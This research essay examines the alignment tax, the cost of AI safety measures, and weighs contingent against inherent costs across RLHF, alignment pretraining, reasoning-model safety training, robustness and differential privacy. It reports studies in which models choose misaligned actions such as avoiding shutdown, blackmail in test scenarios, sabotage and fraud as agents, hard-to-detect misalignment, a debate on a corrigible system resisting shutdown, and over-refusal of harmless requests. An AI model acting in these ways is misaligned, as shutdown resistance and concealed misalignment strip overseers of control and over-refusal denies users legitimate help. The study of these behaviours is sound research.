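# Safety measures whose cost is inherent and cannot be engineered away

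## What the alignment tax is, and when a safety cost counts as inherent

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that try to do what people want them to do. Paul Christiano, who once ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, gave roughly that definition on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP. A misaligned system tries to do something else, and the main worry in the field is that very capable misaligned systems could do irreversible harm. Some protections against this are in use and others are only proposed. Most have a cost, such as months of extra work, more computing power, or a product that does less.

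The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the extra cost, in performance, money or time, of building and using a safe AI system instead of the best unsafe alternative. It ranges from zero, where nobody has a reason to build the unsafe version, to a maximum where safe AI is worth no more than having no AI. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an example near the maximum: AI systems like those of 2010 cannot cause a catastrophe, but a proposal to build nothing better would fail because newer systems are so valuable that many developers would build them anyway.

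### Where the idea comes from

The idea goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's, takes longer because it needs extra code and testing, and because the builders cannot do everything the fastest way. He imagined two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One hurries where it can while keeping its chance of success above 25 per cent, and the other takes every shortcut. Yudkowsky proposed that the careful project would need at least 50 per cent more time or two more years, whichever is less. He argued largely by analogy with space probes, hospital equipment and NASA software written at 100 times the usual cost per line, so the figure is an engineer's rule of thumb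 rather than a measurement. His argument also leaves open whether the delay would shrink as people got better at the work.

Christiano popularized the term. In a talk published in 2020, *Current Work in AI Alignment*, he described two ways of dealing with the tax. People can reduce it, by favouring the kinds of AI they already know how to align or by finding ways to align the others. Or they can pay it, by persuading individual developers to accept it or by helping groups of developers coordinate.

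Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping untrusted AI systems under control, makes nearly the same division in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. It separates better safety techniques, which provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness, from a larger safety budget, which means the developer will give up more usefulness. With a large enough budget, a developer refrains from training or releasing a model whose risks it cannot mitigate. If research cannot remove some part of the tax, the developer can get that safety only by giving up the usefulness.

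### Three kinds of tax

Jan Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written while he worked at OpenAI, sorts the costs by the form they take:

- A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. The first version of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, scored worse on some standard tests of question answering and translation.
- A development tax is the effort and money that alignment takes. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5 to 20 per cent of what GPT-3, the model underneath it, had cost to develop.
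- A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between a freshly trained model and one aligned enough to release. For GPT-3 this took about nine months, and by the time of the essay about three.

Developers can trade some of these taxes against each other. If an aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match an unaligned one, Leike counts that as a performance tax of 100 per cent, because every task takes twice the computing power. He also warns against reading too much into the fall from nine months to three, because the saving came from reusing data and code, and more capable models will at some point need different techniques.

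Machine-learning papers often use the term more narrowly. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards, while *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts both the lost ability and the difficulty of implementing a technique. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety training "inevitably" brings. Another survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), does not assume that the loss is unavoidable, and treats the evidence as a reason to measure safety and usefulness together. This seems better, because whether the loss can be avoided is an empirical question that a definition should not settle. A before-and-after score cannot settle it either, because it measures the effect of one method on one model, and another method might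 have done less damage.

### Contingent cost and inherent cost

A small formula helps to keep the question straight. It is an analytical aid only, because nobody can list everything that a developer could build. Let V be the developer's payoff, meaning whatever its decisions in fact serve: revenue, speed of research, reputation. Let P be everything the developer could build, and S the part of P that satisfies a given protection. Then

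$$\text{cost} = \max_{P} V - \max_{S} V$$

The cost is the payoff from the best system the developer could build without the protection, minus the payoff from the best system it could build within it. Everything in S is also in P, so the best system in S can never have a higher payoff than the best system in P. The cost therefore cannot be negative, as long as V stays fixed and the developer always finds the best option available.

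Better techniques can make a protected system more valuable without weakening the protection. Suppose the best unrestricted system is worth 100 and the best protected one is worth 80. Researchers then find a better way to provide the same protection, and the protected system's value rises to 97. At least 17 of the original cost of 20 was contingent, meaning it was due to the limits of existing techniques. If no possible technique can recover the remaining 3, that 3 is the cost floor, and the protection has an inherent cost. Many real protections probably have both contingent and inherent costs.

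The comparison is always with the best unsafe system available at the same time. Next year's safe system may far outperform this year's unsafe one and still carry as large a tax as before, because unsafe systems will have improved too.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), which presents a mathematical model of developers racing to build a dangerous technology, mentions in a footnote a self-driving mode that works only on highways. This restriction sets a floor on the cost of safety, because no improvement to the car can recover the value of the self-driven trips across town that it forbids. A safety cost is inherent only when what the measure forbids is itself a source of value. A duty to test cars before sale costs only the time and money that testing takes, since nobody wants an untested car for its own sake, and quicker tests reduce that cost.

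Research could also make the highway car so safe in town that nobody needs the rule. The rule would still cost as much as before, but the owner could drop it. So we can't say whether a cost is inherent until we state the protection exactly. "Stay on the highway" and "do not hit anyone" are different protections with different minimum costs, even if people adopt the first to achieve the second.

### Negative taxes, small floors and who pays

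Some writers hold that the tax can be negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) points to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Researchers developed it partly for safety, and the leading companies all adopted it because it makes a much better product. Leike reports that human raters, on average, preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion.

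This is compatible with the formula if developers had not yet found the best system within their reach and a safety project led them to a better one. Once everybody knows the technique, the best unrestricted system uses it too, so zero would still be the true minimum. A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* made this objection, arguing that raters told to reward helpfulness and ignore harmlessness would be unlikely to produce a less capable model and might produce a more capable one. Another commenter observed that alignment work can make AI more useful on average while the nearest dangerous system remains easier to build than the nearest safe one. Both objections seem right, but in practice safety research still sometimes brings enough benefit to make up for the effort it takes.

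A negative tax can also appear when V includes the cost of accidents. A developer that chose its system by sales alone and then had to pay for the damage might have earned more with the protected system. How much of the cost of accidents V includes depends on customers and the law. Jensen and colleagues expect little or no safety tax where only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Boaz Barak (2025) expects safety to become critical to usefulness as AI systems act more on their own, but he warns that markets and institutions adapt more slowly than the technology. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) suggests changing the payoff directly with a literal tax, equal to a system's revenue multiplied by its degree of misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, so the tax would take all the revenue from a fully misaligned system. The main difficulty is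 measuring misalignment.

An inherent cost may also be tiny. A rule against helping anyone build one particular weapon blocks requests that almost no honest customer makes, so hardly anyone would notice the cost, even though it can't be reduced to zero. A contingent cost that halves a product's value and will take ten years of research to remove is a much bigger obstacle for the developer who has to bear it now.

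The formula gives the private cost borne by the developer who adopts the protection. Even a monopolist bears this cost. Leike notes that each day of delay loses money if customers would have paid for the unaligned model.

Relative cost is what a developer loses compared with rivals who skip the protection. In the race model of Jensen and colleagues, a developer's chance of winning equals its own performance divided by the total performance of everyone in the race. Two equal developers each have a 50 per cent chance. If one adopts a protection that cuts its performance by a tenth, its chance drops to about 47 per cent (90 out of 190). If both adopt it, each has a 50 per cent chance again, so neither bears a relative cost.

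The two systems are still a tenth weaker, so the people who use them get less from them. This loss is the social cost, meaning what society as a whole gives up for a protection, no matter who bears the loss. The social cost has to be weighed against the harm that the protection prevents, but developers have only weak incentives to count that harm in full, because in the same model a disaster hurts every developer, whichever one caused it, and each considers only its own losses.

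How much a given loss of performance matters therefore depends a good deal on the setting. Leike thought that even a 10 per cent tax might be prohibitive in the market for language models, where customers can easily switch supplier. He could imagine accepting a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax for AI systems that do alignment research, because those systems do not have to compete for customers.

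### Four protections and three views of their cost

Four protections look costly by their nature, because each of them rules out something that people want.

- Withholding dangerous capabilities means keeping a model from learning or sharing what could help someone cause mass harm, and it gives up the protective uses of the same knowledge, since much of it is dual-use: it serves defence as well as attack.
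- Building systems that do not pursue goals or plan far ahead gives up some or all of the work of agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals by choosing and carrying out actions over many steps.
- Slowing development and deployment means training or releasing models later than a developer could, and it gives up whatever good they would have done in the meantime.
- Requiring human approval means that a system must wait for a person's consent before it takes certain actions, and it gives up speed, along with some of the labour that automation was meant to save.

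The protection against goals and long plans has two versions, non-agentic systems and myopic systems. A non-agentic system answers, predicts or explains but does not pursue goals by acting. Dung and Mai discuss one such design, Scientist AI, which would explain observations and answer questions while stating how uncertain it is. A myopic system may act, but its developers have trained or designed it to optimize only for the near-term results of its actions. A waiting period is a narrow version of slowing down in which, for a fixed time, a developer may not use a new model to build its successors.

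People who accept that these protections cost something today disagree about whether they always will. One view holds that research can bring the cost close to zero, so that developers will adopt safe designs without much persuasion. Another holds that some protections will always cost something because they forbid what makes a system useful. A third view accepts that some costs are unavoidable and holds that developers will bear them only if they share them under common rules or if governments impose them.

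## The view that research can bring the cost of safety close to zero

People who think research can bring the cost of safety close to zero accept that safety has often had a cost. They attribute that cost to immature techniques, and they can point to measured costs that shrank or turned into gains. They also expect customers to pay for reliable systems, and they argue that a system people could trust would need far fewer restrictions.

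### Taxes that shrank or changed sign

The first version of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) combined the training on human preferences with some of GPT-3's original training, which consists of predicting the next word of ordinary text. This greatly reduced the drop in test performance, and human raters liked the answers just as much. The new version still did worse than GPT-3 at translation and on two tests of reading comprehension.

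*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, compared models of different sizes. After this training, the small models did worse on many tests. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters got better at answering questions without worked examples, and did about as well as before with them. The effect on ability thus went from harmful to neutral or beneficial as models grew, which is encouraging because developers have kept building larger ones.

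Both teams added safety at the end of training, but more recent work starts earlier. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model got ordinary web text, and another got text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, the researchers added synthetic articles, stories and lecture transcripts, about 1 per cent of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in the texts added for one model and well in those added for the other. The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions that describe a situation and offer two actions. The misaligned action always had some practical appeal, such as letting the AI avoid being shut down.

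The baseline model, trained on ordinary text, chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. Filtering reduced this to 31 per cent, and adding the documents about well-behaved AI reduced it to 9 per cent. On a separate set of questions that had no matching documents, the rate fell from 40 to 6 per cent, so the model had not just memorized the answers. After all four models went through the same further training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the baseline still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on the documents about well-behaved AI.

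The average score on seven tests of ability fell from 49 per cent to between 45 and 47. Adding the documents only late in training kept the loss to about two percentage points and preserved most of the benefit. The team could not afford to repeat the runs, so some of the loss may be due to chance.

A bigger doubt is whether the documents do much for stronger models. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes an experiment with the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The documents made no significant difference to the model's ability, but most of their effect on behaviour faded after the model was trained to reason. On realistic tests of agents, it made no clear difference whether the model had been trained on documents about good AI, documents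 about bad AI, or neither, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can be made safer without losing ability.

Other documents may work better. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably. The rate of blackmail in a test scenario fell from 65 to 19 per cent, and the gains from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

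Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, even report a negative tax. They trained small open models on safety problems and general problems together, all written in one format that covers the goal, the relevant knowledge and the likely consequences. In their 8-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate fell from 25.4 to 4.9 per cent, while the average score on general tests rose from 70.3 to 77.1. The general problems probably account for much of that rise, though, so a fairer comparison would be with a model given the same amount of extra training on general problems alone.

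### What safety training costs reasoning models

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu et al., 2025) found much larger losses in s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, after it was trained on 1,000 harmful questions with safe replies. In one version, DirectRefusal, every reply was a short stock thought followed by a flat refusal. In the other, the replies came from the SafeChain dataset and contained long reasoning.

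| Model | Average reasoning score (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training in reasoning | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| After training in reasoning | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.31 | 30.8 |

The flat refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but they left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered its reasoning score by about seven points and removed only half of the harmful answers.

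Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable, at least when safety training follows reasoning training, but in their own results the cost varied so much with the model and the data that it doesn't look inherent. On a graduate-level science test, a second model, DeepSeek32B, lost only one point after training on SafeChain, while a third, LIMO32B, lost eight and gave slightly more harmful answers than before. Huang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek32B lost so little because another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain replies, so they resembled its own writing. However, DeepSeek32B also gained little safety, as its harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent.

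Later work followed up this lead. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) traces part of the tax to training on text the model would not have written, and reports a better trade-off when the model learns from its own answers. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists other remedies, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning while safety training changes the rest.

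The boldest claim comes from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, who say that their method effectively eliminates the tax. Each step of training moves a model's parameters in some direction. Let $g_s$ be the direction that improves safety and $g_r$ the direction that improves reasoning. When the two partly oppose each other, their product $g_s \cdot g_r$ is negative, and the method removes the part of the safety step that would damage reasoning:

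$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s \cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

If there is no conflict, the second term is zero and the safety step is unchanged. For small enough steps, the corrected safety step does not harm reasoning. But when the conflict is severe, the correction removes almost all of the safety step, so the method also selects the reasoning examples that conflict least with that step.

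It seems to work on the usually reported scores. The average for a 7-billion-parameter model went from 65.50 to 64.82, and for a 14-billion-parameter model from 73.35 to 73.84. But Sun and colleagues also tested harmless requests that look like harmful ones. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.67 per cent of these, and the safety-trained one refused 47.67 per cent. Further training on harmless requests brought this down to 22.33 per cent, while the safety score slipped from 98.99 to 96.05. An ordinary customer would meet far fewer refusals, because these requests are designed to trick the model. Still, refusing harmless requests makes a model less useful, and a tax measured only by reasoning scores leaves this out.

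### The dispute over accuracy and robustness

In image recognition, researchers proved that a safety cost was inherent, at least in theory. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. A robust classifier still labels the altered photograph correctly. The usual way to build one is adversarial training, in which the classifier is trained on altered images, but this usually makes it less accurate on ordinary ones.

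Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a toy problem with two classes. Each example has one strong feature, which points to the correct class with probability $p$, say 95 per cent. It also has many weak features, each only slightly correlated with the class. A classifier that averages the weak features can be right more than 99 per cent of the time, because their errors cancel out. But an attacker who shifts every weak feature by a small amount can reverse all the correlations at once, so that the average points to the wrong class. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the general result, a robust classifier has to ignore such features and accept lower accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's ordinary error rate is at most $\delta$, then

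$$\text{accuracy under attack} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p$ at 95 per cent and an error rate of 1 per cent, accuracy under attack can't exceed 19 per cent. Better training methods can't raise this limit, because it applies to every possible classifier. The trade-off is clearly inherent, since the extra accuracy comes from the weak features that robustness rules out.

Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, doubted that real photographs are like this. The conflict arises when an attack can make an example of one class look like a typical example of the other, so they measured how far apart the classes are. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.21 in at least one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual attack changes each pixel by only about 0.03. Given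 all the images of each class, one could therefore build a classifier that is both accurate and robust. They attributed the observed losses to training methods, which either fail to make the classifier's output change smoothly enough or don't carry over well to new images.

This is a good argument against treating the cost as inherent, but it shows only that a suitable classifier exists, and nobody knows where all the images lie. Recent theory has the same limitation. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) studies two-class problems where the classifier can be arbitrarily complex. It proves that if an attack can move an example by a distance $\varepsilon$, the boundary between the classes shifts from its best position by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or a constant times $\varepsilon$ if the best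 boundary is smooth. So robustness to very small attacks should reduce accuracy very little. This is compatible with the toy problem, where the attack is large compared with the signal in each weak feature.

Their guarantee for finite data requires a number of examples that grows roughly as $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $C$ is between 1.5 and 3. Ignoring constants, that is at least $10^{15}$ examples for ten inputs with $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, and a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 inputs.

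In practice, robust classifiers are still less accurate than ordinary ones. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust classifiers with ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design. The robust ones were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the images and the type of attack. A robust classifier beat its ordinary counterpart in only two cases, by about 0.4 of a point each time. The gap to the best ordinary classifiers has narrowed, but in 2024, the latest year covered, it was still more than 6 points on CIFAR-10 and more than 13 on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

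So the loss may well be avoidable in principle for real photographs, but researchers have not yet removed it, which matters to anyone choosing a classifier now. Bunzel suggests that a buyer might accept a loss of 2 points as an insurance premium, while a loss of 10 could make the product unusable.

### Process supervision and what customers pay for

People who expect the tax to disappear also argue that competition will push developers toward safety. Customers don't want a system that invents facts or deletes the wrong files, so a developer that makes its systems more reliable should sell more of them, and its rivals will have to follow. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls a related hope a "race to the top".

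Process supervision once looked like a good example. It rewards a model for each correct step of its reasoning, whereas outcome supervision rewards only the final answer. Its appeal for safety is that people approve the reasoning itself, so the model has less opportunity to reach a good result by unacceptable means. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tested both methods on competition mathematics. They trained two reward models, which score solutions, one on individual steps and the other on final answers, and used each to choose among many attempted solutions. The model trained on steps chose a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of the problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for the other. OpenAI called this a negative alignment tax, at least in mathematics, and hoped it would encourage other developers to adopt process supervision.

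The next generation of reasoning models mostly moved away from rewarding individual reasoning steps. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek listed process rewards among its unsuccessful attempts. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning or to tell whether a step was correct without human labels, which they couldn't collect on a large scale. A model can also learn to exploit the mistakes of the reward model that scores its steps, and retraining the reward model takes more computing power. DeepSeek instead relied mainly on simple rules that check the final answer. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, such rewards then became the prevailing method.

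The two results are compatible. OpenAI used its reward model to choose among finished solutions, and DeepSeek agreed that process rewards are useful for that. But the advantage didn't carry over to large-scale training, where rewarding outcomes was simpler and worked well. Because the tax is measured against the best unsafe alternative, a negative tax can disappear when someone improves that alternative.

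Customers were paying for correct answers and cared little how the model had learned to produce them. This is a general weakness of the economic argument. Customers will pay to avoid failures they notice and bear themselves, but they have much less reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers, or against a disaster so rare that no customer has experienced one.

### Whether trustworthy systems would need fewer restrictions

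One argument for this view is that solving alignment would remove the need for most of the protections whose cost is inherent. People want to approve an AI system's actions, limit its planning or delay its release largely because they don't know what it will do. If they knew that it would do what they wanted, they could drop these measures, just as they could let a self-driving car leave the highway once it could drive safely in town.

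This view is plausible for everyday work. An office that has used a system for a year without trouble will probably stop checking every email it drafts. The view is harder to defend when the stakes are high, because people then need great confidence that the system is trustworthy. Suppose that approving an action costs one dollar of somebody's time, and that a bad action would do ten million dollars' worth of damage. If the approver catches every bad action, approval is worth its cost until the chance of a bad action falls below one in ten million. By a standard statistical rule, if a system passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. Lowering that bound to one in ten million would take 30 million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble the real situations. The question set in *Alignment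 Pretraining* has 4,174 questions, so even a perfect score would only lower the bound to about one in 1,400.

Tests can also mislead in ways that running more of them would not fix. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about a fictional charter for dispatching trading ships, which sometimes requires a more expensive crew. They then taught it the job with 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When they repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples changed to favour profit, the figure fell to 13 per cent. Yet in conversation both versions showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about equally, so conversation alone would have had trouble distinguishing them.

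Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on scenarios similar to a misalignment test improved its results on that test but did not reduce misalignment on other automated checks. They warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure that frontier models still show when working as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

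Better verification methods may come, perhaps from looking inside models instead of testing them from outside, and supporters of this view want research on them. Until then, people who can't verify that a system is trustworthy still have to accept the burden of approval and restrictions. Verification also takes time, so it brings back some of the delay that trust was supposed to remove.

Misuse is a separate problem, because a system that faithfully does what users want will also do what malicious users want. Developers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, and filters against misuse have become cheaper. But a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner can ask the same question in the same words. Even a perfectly trustworthy system would have no better way to tell them apart, so it would still have to refuse some honest people or help some dangerous ones.

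## The view that some protections must cost something

People who think some protections must cost something believe many safety problems resemble the case of the vaccine researcher and the would-be poisoner. They accept that research has removed some costs and will remove others, but give four separate arguments that it can't remove all of them.

### Giving up something valuable

The most general argument is that the protection consists in not having or not doing something that is worth more to somebody than any substitute, so some cost always remains. If a car drives itself only on highways, for example, a person still has to drive it on other roads. A company that forbids its AI system to make payments without a signature may find cheaper ways to enforce the rule, but it will still miss bargains that expire while everyone who could sign is asleep.

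The argument is valid, but it shows only that there is a cost, not how large it is. The cost may be tiny, as with a rule against helping anyone build one particular weapon. Its size depends on how good the best permitted alternative is, which can change. A ban on AI systems making unsupervised payments has almost no cost while they are too unreliable for anyone to want them to do so. The cost grows once they become reliable, so progress can make an inherent cost larger.

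### One skill with two uses

Fixing a flaw in a program requires finding it first, which is also much of an attacker's work. If a helpful task and a harmful task need the same skill, keeping that skill out of the system prevents both, however precisely the skill is removed. There is a similar theorem about advice that anyone can read, covered in the discussion of dangerous knowledge below.

This argument gives a better estimate of the loss, which is roughly the value of the skill's honest uses. The best objection is that developers can limit who uses a system even when they can't remove its harmful skills without removing useful ones. For example, a developer could give a flaw-finding system to the people who maintain important software a month before anyone else gets it. Limiting access sacrifices less than withholding the skill from everyone, but it also protects less, since criminals may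 fool the checks or steal the model. The skills needed to fix software and to attack it may also overlap only partly, since repairing a flaw that somebody has already reported doesn't require the ability to discover new ones.

### Waiting for people while rivals do not

Suppose a project takes 99 days of work, plus one day for people to approve the important decisions. A rival that skips approval finishes 1 per cent sooner. Then suppose better AI cuts the work to one day, while approval still takes a day because people think no faster. The careful developer now takes twice as long as its rival. If customers or military advantage go to whoever is faster, the system that waits for people will lose. The writer Gwern Branwen has argued much the same about systems that only give advice. Christiano made the related point to Filan that if handing work to AI is very efficient and nothing else comes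 close, people have no good way to opt out.

Handicaps other than speed are possible. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano imagined that unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the rest. If people divide into 99 groups, each as effective as the unaligned AI, they should end up with 99 per cent of the influence over the future. This relies on the assumption in the title, which is that for any strategy the unaligned AI could use to gain influence, a group of people with the same resources has one that works about as well and lets them decide later what to do with the influence.

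Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail, and in several, people are at a disadvantage because of what they want to protect. An AI system that doesn't need a healthy planet could threaten to release a plague. Someone who doesn't mind if the world ends can take gambles that others can't. He still considered the assumption close enough to the truth to be useful, though he named not solving alignment as the most important way it could fail.

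A corrigible system lets people correct it and switch it off. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, argued in the comments that if such a system respects its user's short-term preferences, it also has to respect the user's mistakes, while an unaligned rival can plan far ahead without that constraint. He compared the user to someone playing chess against a superhuman program, who may realize that the opponent is getting better positions but can do nothing about it except let another program choose every move.

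Christiano answered that a short-term preference can be very broad, such as a wish to gain influence that the user can direct later. He argued that users who see their rivals gathering more useful resources will want their own systems to do the same, and that those systems can search for plans just as an unaligned system would. Dai suspected that Christiano was switching between two meanings of "preferences", a narrow one that made the system sound safe and a broad one that made it sound competitive. Christiano replied that he intended the narrow designs for one step of training, and that by preferences he meant what people would want on reflection. Dai pointed out that a system might resist its user's attempt to switch it off if it concluded that the user, on reflection, would want it to keep running. Christiano allowed that people might want to enforce corrigibility in all cases, even against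 their preferences on reflection, to be more robust against errors.

This last answer has an inherent cost, because the system would have to stop even when it was right to continue. Christiano seems correct in his broader reply that a system that serves people doesn't have to limit itself to plans they could have thought of. But people then have to trust plans they can't check for themselves, so the reply doesn't work for a protection that requires them to understand and approve each plan.

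The competition argument is weak in a different way, because it depends on what rivals do. If every developer waits a day for approval, none falls behind, and all that remains is society's loss from the delay. People may also be able to stop rivals from skipping the protection. Christiano notes that a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad without matching its strategy. So the argument gives a reason to expect that a lone developer will lose by being careful, if the approval prevents too few damaging errors to make up for the wait. It doesn't prove that society loses much from the protection.

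### Evidence that takes time to arrive

Some harms appear slowly. A week of testing cannot show whether people who rely on an AI system will gradually lose the ability to check its work. Suppose the protection is to wait for evidence about such harms before releasing a system widely, and that this evidence comes only from real use and cannot be gathered faster. Then even perfect testers would have to wait, and everyone would go without some of the system's benefits in the meantime. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes competitiveness in date from competitiveness in performance and cost, since a system that is excellent and cheap can still lose because it arrives late.

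One reply is that much of the evidence depends on how much a system is used rather than how much time passes. A million copies running for one day provide as much experience as one copy running for about 2,700 years, so rare but sudden failures may turn up quickly. A developer can also release a system to a few customers first and watch for trouble, which limits the loss to the benefits other customers miss while they wait.

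These methods help less with harms that build up slowly, and the evidence may come too late to be useful. Christiano told Filan that once people have handed most work to AI systems, they may be unable to take it back when they find that things are going badly. People who want to learn from using these systems therefore have to keep that use small enough to reverse, and that restriction is itself a cost.

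### A proven cost: differential privacy

None of these arguments includes a numerical estimate. Differential privacy, which guarantees that a model reveals almost nothing about any single record in its training data, is a useful comparison. A short proof shows that it must reduce accuracy, and researchers have measured how much it does so in practice.

Take a set of training data $D$, and let $D'$ be the same data with one record blanked out. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models. If $M$ is the training method and $O$ is any set of possible results, the guarantee requires that

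$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

and that the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure.

The usual method limits how much each record can change the model in one training step, then adds enough random noise to hide any single record's effect. The noise also obscures what the model learns from many records together, but to a lesser degree, because their effects add up while the noise stays the same size. Developers therefore process very large batches of records at each step.

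A cleverer method could use less noise, but it couldn't avoid every loss. Suppose that one record states which of 1,000 villages a woman comes from, and nothing else in the data gives a clue. A model trained without that record would name the right village once in 1,000 tries, on average. The guarantee allows the record to multiply this chance by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus $\delta$. With $k$ equally likely answers,

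$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{k} + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 2 and a negligible $\delta$, the model can be right at most 0.74 per cent of the time, whereas an ordinary model could memorize the answer. This limit applies to every method that meets the guarantee. It rises quickly when the fact appears in several records, because $r$ records can multiply the chance of a correct answer by up to $e^{r\varepsilon}$. Three records raise the limit to about 40 per cent, and with four the formula no longer rules out perfect accuracy.

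Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, in September 2025. The model's privacy guarantee has an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2, and each protected record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (VaultGemma Team, 2025). The team compared the model with Gemma 3, a recent non-private model of the same size, and with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

| Test (% correct) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
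|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Google said that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. That is a long lag in a field that moves so fast, and GPT-2 still did better than VaultGemma on HellaSwag. In return, the team found no memorization. They gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million passages from its training data, and it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately, whereas every non-private Gemma model sometimes did.

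The gap with Gemma 3 was about 29 points on trivia but only 3 on a test of common sense about social situations. We would expect roughly this pattern if private training mainly keeps a model from learning rare facts. In a post also called *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially does not know a fact that occurs in only one training sequence.

However, the proof explains only part of what researchers have measured. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained GPT-2 on made-up facts with different amounts of noise. At $\varepsilon = 13$, the model learned none of them, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. At that level of privacy, the limit above would allow a model to learn a fact from a single record unless the question had more than 440,000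 possible answers. So most of the loss in this small experiment probably came from the training method, and a better method might recover some of it.

Ramesh and colleagues also had VaultGemma write encyclopedia articles and used another model to check the claims. On science topics, 39.5 per cent of its claims agreed with the real article, compared with 50.3 per cent for Gemma 2 2B, which had the same mixture of training data but twice as many parameters. VaultGemma's articles left out some of what it had failed to learn, but they also contained invented claims. The guarantee makes ignorance of rare facts unavoidable, but a model could respond that it doesn't know instead of inventing an answer. Ramesh and colleagues did not test whether further training would teach VaultGemma to do this.

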